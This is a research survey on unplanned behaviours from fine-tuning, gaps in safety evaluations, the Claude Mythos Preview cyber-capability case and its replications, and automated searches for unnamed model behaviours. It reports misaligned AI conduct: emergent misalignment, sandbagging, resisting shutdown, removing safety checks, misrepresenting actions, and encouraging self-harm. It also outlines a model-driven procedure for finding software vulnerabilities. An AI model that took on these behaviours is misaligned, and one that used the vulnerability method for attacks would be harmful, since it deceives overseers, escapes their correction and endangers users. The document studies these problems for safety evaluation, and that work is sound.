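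Fine-tuning can produce a behaviour that nobody targeted. Betley and colleagues' model praised Nazis even though they had no examples of a model doing so, and Li and colleagues report that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. Researchers who produced side effects on purpose had to specify them first. Hahm and colleagues wrote each hidden behaviour into their documents, and Ye and colleagues wrote a test and detailed scoring rules for each behaviour before searching for data that would cause it.

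Researchers also need suitable questions to notice an unplanned behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, and the resulting model scored 0 percent on their 44 questions, a result that alone would have suggested the training had no side effects. They suspected subtler changes and ran three more tests, which showed that the model had become more likely to give confident answers that required tools it did not have, to remove safety checks, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

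Ye and colleagues' 18 tests have the same limit, since they would have missed a change in any behaviour they did not cover. Their questions were also single messages, so they could not have revealed anything like Gemma's distress, which builds up over a conversation. As the fish recipes show, even a question on the right subject can miss a side effect if it lacks some detail that resembles the training data. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) instead compares a model's internals before and after training.

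### Predicting side effects from the data

If people could predict a dataset's side effects by reading it, they would have a better idea of which questions to ask. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) sets out this task and reports that neither people nor leading language models do it well.

Ye and colleagues used 64 of their datasets to test 21 machine-learning researchers, who had to choose which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. In 63 percent of cases they chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause, but guessing would have scored 50 percent because most datasets caused several. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent. It often answered "resisting shutdown", which was usually correct. When the only correct answer was the behaviour that the search had aimed for, the model scored 57 percent and the researchers 21 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Language models are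 therefore already considerably better than the experts in the study at predicting what a dataset will cause, at least when they can choose from a list.

In a test more relevant to discovery, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and proposed up to four side effects in its own words, without a list to choose from. One of its proposals fully matched the intended behaviour for 19 percent of the datasets and partially matched it for another 37 percent. An evaluator could turn such proposals into new questions, including questions about behaviours they had not thought of. This experiment scored the proposals only against behaviours the researchers already had in mind, so it does not show how often the method would find a new one.

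Predictions based on a model's internals have so far addressed the narrower question of which prompts will draw the worst answers after training. Li and colleagues' distances and similar measurements in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) indicate this before training, but both groups had to decide in advance to score answers for harmfulness or alignment.

### Brought out or created

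Unexpected behaviour after fine-tuning is evidence about the original model only if the behaviour was already latent in it. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the control model received the same behaviour fine-tuning but never showed the untargeted behaviour, so the link between the two behaviours must have come from the earlier documents.

A control is less conclusive for a natural model. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on their datasets, 72 percent of the datasets raised the intended behaviour in all five. The data may have taught each model the behaviour, or the models may all have already picked up the same latent tendency from similar pretraining text. A control can show that a behaviour is peculiar to one model, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations when every model behaves alike.

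GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, which contains no opinions about Nazis, so it must have got the content of its answers about them from pretraining. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They take this as a sign that the training draws on something already in the model. If they are right, the model could already produce such answers, and the training made it more likely to do so unprompted.

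The evaluator can also look for the behaviour before any training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, and 7 percent of its answers to their questions were misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems, a behaviour the researchers had not known about. Fine-tuning the model on harmless text written by people raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as triple, but they were mostly of the same types as before. Because the researchers had tested the model beforehand, they could tell that the training had amplified an existing tendency.

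Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that evaluators using a misalignment rate can mistake lost ability for changed behaviour, so they should check whether the model still does well on ordinary tasks.

Nearly all this evidence concerns propensities, but fine-tuning can also bring out skills. In password-locked models, training on one subject unlocked skills in others. A surprising skill would also be easier to interpret than a surprising opinion. If a model trained on recipes began to solve chemistry problems it had always failed, it could hardly have learned the chemistry from the recipes.

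## How evaluators choose what to test for, and what they leave out

Most safety evaluations of large models start from a list of dangers. Evaluators write tasks for each danger, run the model on them and compare the results with thresholds they set beforehand. They are likely to miss a surprising ability unless it relates to a danger on the list.

### Where the lists come from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for four areas: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes the same four areas. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can voluntarily sign the Code as one way to comply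 with EU law, and those that sign must assess all four.

Anthropic organises its list differently. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it tests for dangerous autonomy, the automation of research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, covers cyberattack skills in a separate chapter. Anthropic also had outside groups, including government organisations, test that model in the Code's four areas.

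Evaluators then turn each heading into tasks. For biological weapons, the question under Anthropic's policy is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education produce a known weapon, or help better-equipped groups produce a new one. Specialists questioned the model and compared its answers with what human experts could offer. Biologists with doctorates tried to write plans with its help, and assessors judged whether the plans were feasible. Automated tests covered individual skills. All of these tasks exist because somebody first described a harm and worked out which skills it would take.

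The lists can grow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "Research Categories" for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking. The Code's appendix lists fourteen capabilities, from offensive hacking to controlling physical systems, and states that the list is not exhaustive. But somebody has to think of an ability before adding it. Researchers brought out Gemma's distress by rejecting its puzzle answers eight times in a row, which an evaluator working through these lists would have had little reason to do.

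### Two arguments for trusting the tests

A low score is reassuring only if the model could not have done better. Refusals can lower a score, so developers test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to turn down harmful requests. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on such a version of Mythos Preview and on several copies saved during training. Anthropic gave the model tools, improved the prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest score on each test. Under the Code, companies should give evaluation teams a helpful-only version where one exists.

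A model without refusals may still underperform, either because it is sandbagging or because nobody has found the right prompt. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on demonstrations of a listed capability. If training on good demonstrations does not bring out the ability, a criminal with less data and computing power probably won't manage it either. The Code gives fine-tuning as an example of an elicitation method, and requires evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation as the people they expect to misuse the model.

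Provided the demonstrations are good, both arguments are reasonable, but only for capabilities on the list. GPT-3 had no refusals to remove, yet its ability to program went unnoticed until somebody typed in a docstring. Evaluators also cannot fine-tune a model for a task they have not thought of, or notice that training on another subject has unlocked the ability to do it.

Anthropic is cautious even about listed capabilities. In its system card, it admits that it discovered oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities. Mythos Preview also reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and its staff's opinions.

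### What the EU Code requires

Measure 3.2 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing only for risks a company has already identified. A company that signs the Code first identifies the risks its model poses, then analyses them one at a time. The measure applies to this analysis, and the stated purpose of open-ended testing is to better understand "the systemic risk", meaning the one under analysis. A company analysing cyber offence must therefore look for unexpected behaviour that bears on cyber offence. The measure does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough or how to judge the findings. An appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most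 evaluations, but reserves none of that time for open-ended work.

The listed risks can cover a lot. Loss of control, for example, includes deception, self-replication and resistance to being modified. When companies identify risks, they must also consider incidents and information from models already in use, so a surprise in one model can add a risk to the list for the next. An ability with no visible connection to harm could still go unnoticed until somebody used it harmfully.

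Anthropic's open-ended testing of Mythos Preview was also limited to set subjects. Outside partners could test an early copy as they saw fit, but only for cyber capabilities in one case and AI research in another. Everyday use by staff was less restricted. They had access to a version of the model from February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and the system card has a new section of outputs they found striking or amusing. Everyday use can reveal things nobody planned to test, as long as they come up in ordinary work and somebody thinks they are worth reporting.

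### Abilities found after release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers published in 2025, lists monitoring and intervening after deployment as one of three main research areas.

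The Code likewise requires companies to monitor their models after release. It suggests collecting feedback from users, paying people who report problems, and watching public forums for new patterns of use. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Users and outside evaluators ask questions that the developer's staff did not write. But by the time they find something, other users may have found it too, and a developer cannot recall a model once it has been available for anyone to download.

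### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic discovered before release that Claude Mythos Preview had an unplanned ability to find and exploit software flaws, because its staff already tested models on cybersecurity. When the company announced the model on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to selected partners, largely because this ability was so strong. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

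The improvement was obvious on a test that Anthropic had already run on an earlier model. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the total makes its skill look broader than it was. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

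Other tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, on every attempt. Carlini and colleagues therefore had it look for undiscovered flaws in real programs. This also ruled out recall, since a model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody has reported. Their procedure was simple:

1. Put the program and its source code on an isolated system.
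2. Have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Starting with the highest-rated files, assign a copy of the model to each one and ask it to find a security vulnerability.
4. Let it read the code, run the program to check its suspicions, and write a report.
5. Have another copy of the model judge whether the report is real and important.

The team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because existing software can confirm them automatically. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that the team had earlier sent to Mozilla were genuine. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports from Mythos Preview and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of them.

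Carlini and colleagues did not know which flaws existed, but they knew what counted as a flaw and could confirm one when they found it. Anthropic says it did not plan for the skill in training, but the company could still measure it because it had security benchmarks and a team of specialists. Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not singled out this ability, and the system card states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy's requirements.

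*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author claims no inside information, questions whether the skill was unplanned and argues that Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning on security tasks. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, so a developer can reward success automatically, and there is plenty of software to practise on. The model's scores also rose far more in security than in most other subjects, a pattern the author associates with targeted training. The post adds that Anthropic's safety tests would have been a convenient starting point for such training.

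Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than the blogger's because Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do, although "explicitly" leaves some room for coding exercises that happened to involve security. If the blogger is right, Mythos Preview resembles Codex, in that a test with an automatic check served as a training target. Evaluators could measure the skill whichever account is right.

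### Repeating the finds with more and less help

Two security companies soon tested whether ordinary models could do the same, using prompting without fine-tuning. Both sell products in this field, and each drew a conclusion that suits its business.

AISLE builds systems that use AI models to find and repair software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes showing small or cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. For a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, he gave eight models the faulty function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) and some context, including where its input came from. All eight detected the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. One of the eight explained it fully, and another described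 the code as robust.

Fort says these tests did not require models to find flaws from scratch. He argues that a well-designed system would do the narrowing down, so the choice of model matters less than the system around it.

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort followed up by running six models three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Three of the models raised a false alarm in all three of their runs on the repaired code. These three had described the original flaw correctly, so they were not just guessing, but a user could not tell from their bare "yes" whether the code was safe. If models flagged ordinary sound code at the same rate, which Fort did not test, a reviewer would get about 670 false alarms from 1,000 sound functions.

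Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test that gave models less help. The company gave five models the whole file containing each of the same two flaws, simply asked them to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times per flaw. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer, and a model named the right function as its main finding in only three.

When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, the models came closer. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of the mechanism in every run. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 identified all three necessary conditions in one run and two of them in the other seven, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time. Semgrep's headline, that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", understates these results.

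Semgrep found that models succeeded reliably only when the prompt described precisely how the flaw worked, and it says AISLE's prompts did this. Fort says his detection prompt gave the function and its context, and concedes that the wording probably encouraged the models to report something. The companies disagree about how much help the prompts gave, but both companies' results show that more help made the task much easier.

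### A scan without pointers

AISLE then tried a search that nobody had narrowed beforehand. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a program that sends every file of a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews its findings over several rounds.

To check the program, Fort ran six models three times each on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs, with each model succeeding between one and three times. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported the flaw in only one of 18 runs. Three of the models were also in the earlier test with the isolated function. Compared with that test, these three models' correct detections fell from nine out of nine to six, while their correct verdicts on the repaired code rose from five to eight. The extra review seems to have removed false alarms along with some real finds,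 although the models also had to read much more code. Fort counted only false reports of that flaw, so the total number of false alarms is unknown.

The table compares the tests on the FreeBSD flaw. The Semgrep rows cover only the three leading closed models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function and its context | 8 of 8 models detected the flaw |
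| Semgrep | The faulty function | Part of the mechanism in 16 of 24 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Part of the mechanism in 2 of 24 runs |
| Fort, scanning program | The whole file, a briefing by the model, and prompts tuned to common flaws | Flaw detected in 13 of 18 runs |

In the two whole-file tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of eight runs with Semgrep's simple request and in all three runs with AISLE's program. The samples are small and the companies scored answers differently, but the prompts probably account for some of the gap. AISLE had tuned its prompts to common kinds of memory error in two programming languages, so they contained much of what security researchers already knew about such flaws.

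Fort then ran the program on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, using coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began to investigate another that had been in the code for about 26 years. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under 100 dollars in model fees.

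This is much better evidence that cheap models can find new flaws than the first test was, but it does not show that they can match Mythos Preview. Most of the surviving findings still needed sorting, and when Fort tried the program on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in the OpenSSL library, it reliably detected only a handful.

### Independent assessments

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no security product to sell, reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized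 for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-protected system.

The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April later completed this one too, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI also points out that some published comparisons used a weaker early copy of the model. Such comparisons can make a released model look less capable than it is.

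Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, most of them measuring how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anyone extending the trend would have expected this level of skill, but probably around November rather than April. Its early arrival was therefore less surprising than the 2022 definition of an emergent ability requires.

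Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of model use to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter.

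The difference in certainty comes partly from the available tests. An evaluator can give a model a known flaw and check whether the model's attack works. A search for unknown flaws is harder to score because nobody has a complete list of them. Leading models had already nearly maxed out every public benchmark Epoch AI found for discovering flaws in source code.

### Confirming a finding and making one

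Everyone who tested models on the publicised flaws knew where to look. Choosing one file out of the 35,000 in the FreeBSD kernel supplies about 15 bits of information:

$$\log_2 35{,}000 \approx 15.1$$

Giving the model only the file that contains the flaw means it doesn't have to search the other 34,999, and the researcher doesn't have to sort through whatever it would have reported in them. Giving it only the faulty function narrows the search further, and describing the flaw leaves it little to do but check an explanation.

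Anthropic's costs show the same effect. Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the best-known flaw, a 27-year-old error, cost under $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have picked out that run beforehand. The total also paid for several dozen other findings.

A replication that starts from a published flaw therefore tests whether a model can recognise that flaw. To compare how well models discover flaws, researchers would have to give each one the same unsearched code and budget, then count the real flaws and the false alarms. AISLE's scan of the kernel came closest, but Mythos Preview did not search the same code under the same conditions.

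Even that comparison would begin with the decision to look for security flaws. Anthropic's testers had made that decision long before Mythos Preview existed, and everyone else learned from their announcement how much there was to find. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* argues that this knowledge is more dangerous than the model's parameters, because other developers can now set up the same kind of training. The author expects openly available models to reach similar skill within a year. AISLE and Semgrep did not fine-tune any models, so their results don't show how much such training would help.

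## Searching for behaviours nobody has named

Anthropic's security researchers could search for unknown software flaws because they knew what counts as a flaw. Someone searching a model for unknown behaviours has no comparable definition, and needs another way to choose inputs and decide which outputs deserve attention. Researchers have tried using ideas generated by another model, written descriptions of broad kinds of harm, and real users' reactions.

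### Tasks that a model invents

In February 2025 Lu, Hu and Clune introduced Automated Capability Discovery, in which one language model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject. The two can be the same model. The loop runs as follows:

1. The scientist reads an earlier task that the subject passed, along with summaries of other tasks, and proposes a new one that might reveal a surprising success or failure.
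2. It writes two versions of the task, the instructions, and a short program that scores the answers. Where a program can't do this alone, as with a short story, it calls on a judge model based on GPT-4o.
3. The subject attempts the task. The scientist sees the result and can revise the task up to five times, for example to remove an ambiguity.
4. The system looks up the five most similar tasks in its archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new".
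5. If it is, the task joins the archive, and the loop starts again.

To find similar tasks, the system turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The description includes whether the subject passed, so a task that resembles an old one can still count as new if the result is different. GPT-4o judges novelty using instructions that only suggest what to consider, such as the subject area, the difficulty and the ability being tested, with no numerical threshold.

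Each main run lasted 5,000 rounds. Afterwards, the researchers grouped the archived tasks into clusters.

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost 450 dollars, or about 9 cents per round, and was still producing new tasks at the end. GPT-4o failed some very simple tasks. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. One success that surprised the researchers was a logic puzzle about five neighbours and their pets. They had searched the web to make sure that the model had not memorised their examples, but this puzzle has the same clues as one that has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may well have recalled the answer.

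The system could not identify surprising results by itself. Paid raters who had used language models marked about 37 percent of the tasks as surprising, which was far too many to be useful. When the researchers asked the model to predict which results people would find surprising, it flagged trivial successes and missed some interesting failures, so they chose the examples by hand. An evaluator who runs this search therefore gets a long list of scored tasks, and a person still has to pick out any that matter.

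### What the scientist can score and think of

The paid raters found most of GPT-4o's tasks coherent and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too high. The agreement was probably weaker on harder tasks, because the raters thought GPT-4o succeeded much less often on them, while its automatic success rate hardly changed with difficulty. The automatic scores are therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where a surprising ability would matter most. The raters' judgments are not fully reliable either, since they had at most two minutes per task.

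One published success shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The views seem to contradict each other, since the heights add up to 7 units in the front view and 5 in the side view. GPT-4o described a pyramid as 3 units high in one sentence and 5 in another, and the judge model passed it. The judge also rejected some correct answers, including two correct solutions to a quadratic equation.

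GPT-4o passed all 41 tasks in the legal cluster but only 54.8 percent of those in advanced mathematics. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because a wrong sum is easier to spot than a badly drafted contract.

A scientist model can score some skills it lacks, such as programming, because the scoring program can run the subject's code. It can't score other skills because it has to make up all the material for its tasks, without access to the internet or files. For example, it could propose the earlier task of identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, but it would have no real posts by known authors to score the answers with.

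The search is also limited by the range of tasks the scientist model proposes. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles produced roughly the same spread of tasks each time. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of a model, but it also suggests that repeating the search with the same scientist will mostly repeat its omissions. Switching the scientist to Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped more. It proposed many tasks similar to GPT-4o's and added stranger ones, such as designing a language for a species that perceives the world by echolocation. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, although models trained on similar text may share some gaps.

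This kind of search would probably have found GPT-3's programming ability, since a scientist that works through ordinary human skills would eventually propose writing a program. The search would be much less likely to find an ability with no human counterpart. The experiments, like Ye and colleagues' tests, used only single questions, so they would also have missed Gemma's distress.

### Later systems that generate tasks

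*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) presents a more efficient system called ACE. A scientist model divides a chosen subject into a hierarchy of abilities and writes tasks for each. ACE then uses the results so far to choose which ability to test next, and estimates the rest from similar abilities. This saves a lot of testing, but the estimates assume that a model performs similarly on similar abilities, and an unexpected ability breaks that pattern. In the experiments, ACE also worked from a fixed set of abilities. The paper acknowledges its reliance on one scientist model to write, check and score the tasks, and suggests a panel of different models instead.

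*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes AC/DC, a system that changes the models as well as the tasks. It makes new models by merging existing ones, and new tasks by adapting earlier ones to a suitable difficulty. It favours models that pass many tasks and models that pass different tasks from the others. It never selects for scores on standard benchmarks, and the paper reports that the resulting collection of models has broader abilities than collections selected for those scores.

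AC/DC comes close to developing abilities without a target, because nobody specifies which skills the models should end up with. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* presents this as a way to avoid the usual practice of starting each training run with a fixed dataset or reward. But selection still depends on whether a model passes a task, so AC/DC wouldn't keep a new model for a skill that no task tests.

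### Searching for prompts

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, starts from a written description of a behaviour and looks for prompts that cause it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that the lab's researchers first turn the description into a rubric, a detailed set of questions for deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour. They then use reinforcement learning to train an investigator model to write prompts, rewarding it when the tested model's reply meets the rubric.

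When a behaviour is very rare, almost every prompt scores zero, so the investigator can't tell which prompts are closer to producing it. In June 2025 Transluce proposed a solution called the propensity bound. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, this is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. A separate proposal model supplies replies, which can include ones the model under test would rarely write.

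The basic mathematics is easiest to see for a behaviour that is either present or absent. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal model writes it. If every reply from the proposal model shows the behaviour, then

$$\log P(\text{behaviour} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)}\right]$$

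Suppose that only two replies show the behaviour, and that the model under test gives one of them once in 10,000 attempts and the other three times. The true rate is 0.04 percent, and a sample of 100 replies has a 96 percent chance of containing neither. If the proposal model writes each reply half the time, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0001}{0.5}\times\frac{0.0003}{0.5}} \approx 0.00035$$

or 0.035 percent, slightly below the true rate. If a change to the prompt doubles the chance of both replies, the bound doubles too. The investigator can then earn a reward for an improvement that 100 ordinary samples would almost certainly have missed.

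A high bound is evidence that a prompt brings out the behaviour, but a low one doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the proposal model may have described it in words that the model under test would never use. Schwettmann adds that these methods find situations in which a behaviour can occur, but don't measure how likely those situations are in the real world.

### WeirdChat

Chowdhury and colleagues used prompt search to build WeirdChat, the catalogue that supplied the false claims of running code in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. They searched six models with openly available parameters and collected over 1,300 patterns of behaviour, with more than 175,000 annotated transcripts. Their white-box method uses access to the model's internals to alter prompts repeatedly, bringing them closer to producing the behaviour. Their black-box method writes and tests many prompts, using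 only the model's replies.

A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored each reply with a rubric of yes-or-no questions. The rubrics took several rounds to get right, because a search for high-scoring replies also finds replies that score high only because the rubric is wrong. The first rubric for self-harm, for example, counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as harmful. In each round, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric where the judge disagreed with those labels. The rounds continued until the judge and the person consistently agreed. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models under test, so it sometimes judged its own replies.

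After the search, the researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns and had the models answer them many more times. A search keeps prompts that worked, including some that worked only by luck, so fresh replies give a fairer estimate of how often a behaviour appears. Some behaviours appeared in about 1 percent of the new replies, and others in nearly all of them. These rates apply only to the prompts tested, and even a behaviour that appears every time won't affect users if nobody types the prompt that triggers it.

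### What the named harms leave out

Chowdhury and colleagues began with five broad kinds of behaviour: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, misrepresentation of the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. They therefore mostly discovered which prompts cause these behaviours and what form the behaviours take. One model encouraged self-harm when a user asked for a ritual to seal a friendship. Another made a sexual advance to a user who asked how to clean kitchen tiles. Safety testers already knew to look for both kinds of reply, but hardly anyone would have thought to test for them with those questions.

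The figure of 1,300 counts groups of similar prompts, so several patterns can be the same behaviour with different triggers. The model's Russian answer to the lifeboat question is more interesting because it does not fit any of the five kinds well. It may be a by-product of the search, though somebody could also have written a rubric for switching languages.

Because the search looks for harm, it misses unexpected skills. A model that unexpectedly wrote a working program would not have met any of these rubrics. The catalogue also misses behaviours that take a whole conversation to develop, since every prompt in it is a single message. *BLOOM-WILT*, a newer search method, covers conversations with several turns. It steers the model's choice of words towards a behaviour, using the probabilities that the same model produces when a prompt asks for that behaviour. This makes rare examples much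 easier to find, but somebody must still describe the behaviour first.

Anthropic researchers search for violations of a character specification, which describes how an assistant should behave, so they don't need a separate rubric for every kind of misconduct. They also search for whole categories of question instead of individual prompts. One model proposes categories and another writes questions within them. Both are trained on real user queries to reflect what people normally ask.

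In one version of the search, the model that proposes categories is trained with a reward based on violations across several questions in a category. The model that writes the questions is not trained, so the questions stay varied and natural. In another version, the system keeps a pool of the worst-scoring questions found so far and uses it to guide the search. The researchers found, for example, that one small Llama model said AI would dominate humanity when asked to predict the future. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons to people who asked what they would need to survive in prison.

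A result of this kind is more useful than a single odd prompt, because many users might ask something in the same category. But the search only finds violations of the specification, so it would miss a behaviour that its writers never considered unless that behaviour broke one of the more general rules. Auditing agents can combine several of these search tools, but when researchers score them on how many planted behaviours they find, the score likewise counts only behaviours that someone thought of in advance.

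### Learning from users' reactions

Chatbot users ask questions that no tester would think of, and they often complain when something goes wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse. The search covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data. Judge models check for the change in mood, assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, and then group similar problems together.

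Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The judges had no list of faults to look for, and some of what they found would be hard to put on such a list. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue when it could have taken the next step. Each question would have been harmless alone, but together they annoyed the user. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows. The damage became clear only when the user ran the macro and came back to complain, so a test that ended with ChatGPT's reply could have missed it.

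As a check, OpenAI compared the problems that judges found in different models and reported that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This matched what users and the company had already said. It is good evidence that the judges can detect real differences without being told what to expect, but OpenAI already knew about these ones.

OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of conversations that human experts had labelled. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 did better than the older o1. The order was the same for F1, a score that rises when a judge finds more of the real problems and falls when it raises more false alarms. Most of the improvement came from finding more of the problems.

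The test set contained a higher share of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so it understates how much trouble false alarms would cause in practice. A judge might flag 90 percent of bad conversations and 5 percent of good ones. If half the conversations are bad, about 95 percent of its flags are correct. If only 1 percent are bad, about 15 percent are correct, and someone has to sort through the false alarms.

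### Failures that don't upset anyone

Even a signal that doubles the chance of finding a violation can miss most of them. Let $s$ be the share of conversations in which the user's mood worsens. If violations are exactly twice as common in those conversations as in the others, the share of all the conversations with violations that the signal picks out is

$$\frac{2s}{(1-s)+2s} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

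If mood worsens in 5 percent of conversations, a perfect judge that read only those would find just under 10 percent of the conversations with violations. If it worsens in 20 percent, the judge would find a third of them. OpenAI has not reported how often mood actually worsens.

Some of the missing violations would be ones users liked. A person who wants praise for a bad plan may leave the conversation happier. Other violations affect someone outside the conversation. In one case Sheahan describes, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge noticed it only because the messages the user wanted rewritten sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

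*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) measured how often users give no sign of a problem when an AI fails. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 79 percent of the failures, the evidence was mixed in 9 percent, and the failure was clearly visible in 12 percent. A monitoring system that relied on complaints, corrections or obvious frustration would miss most failures.

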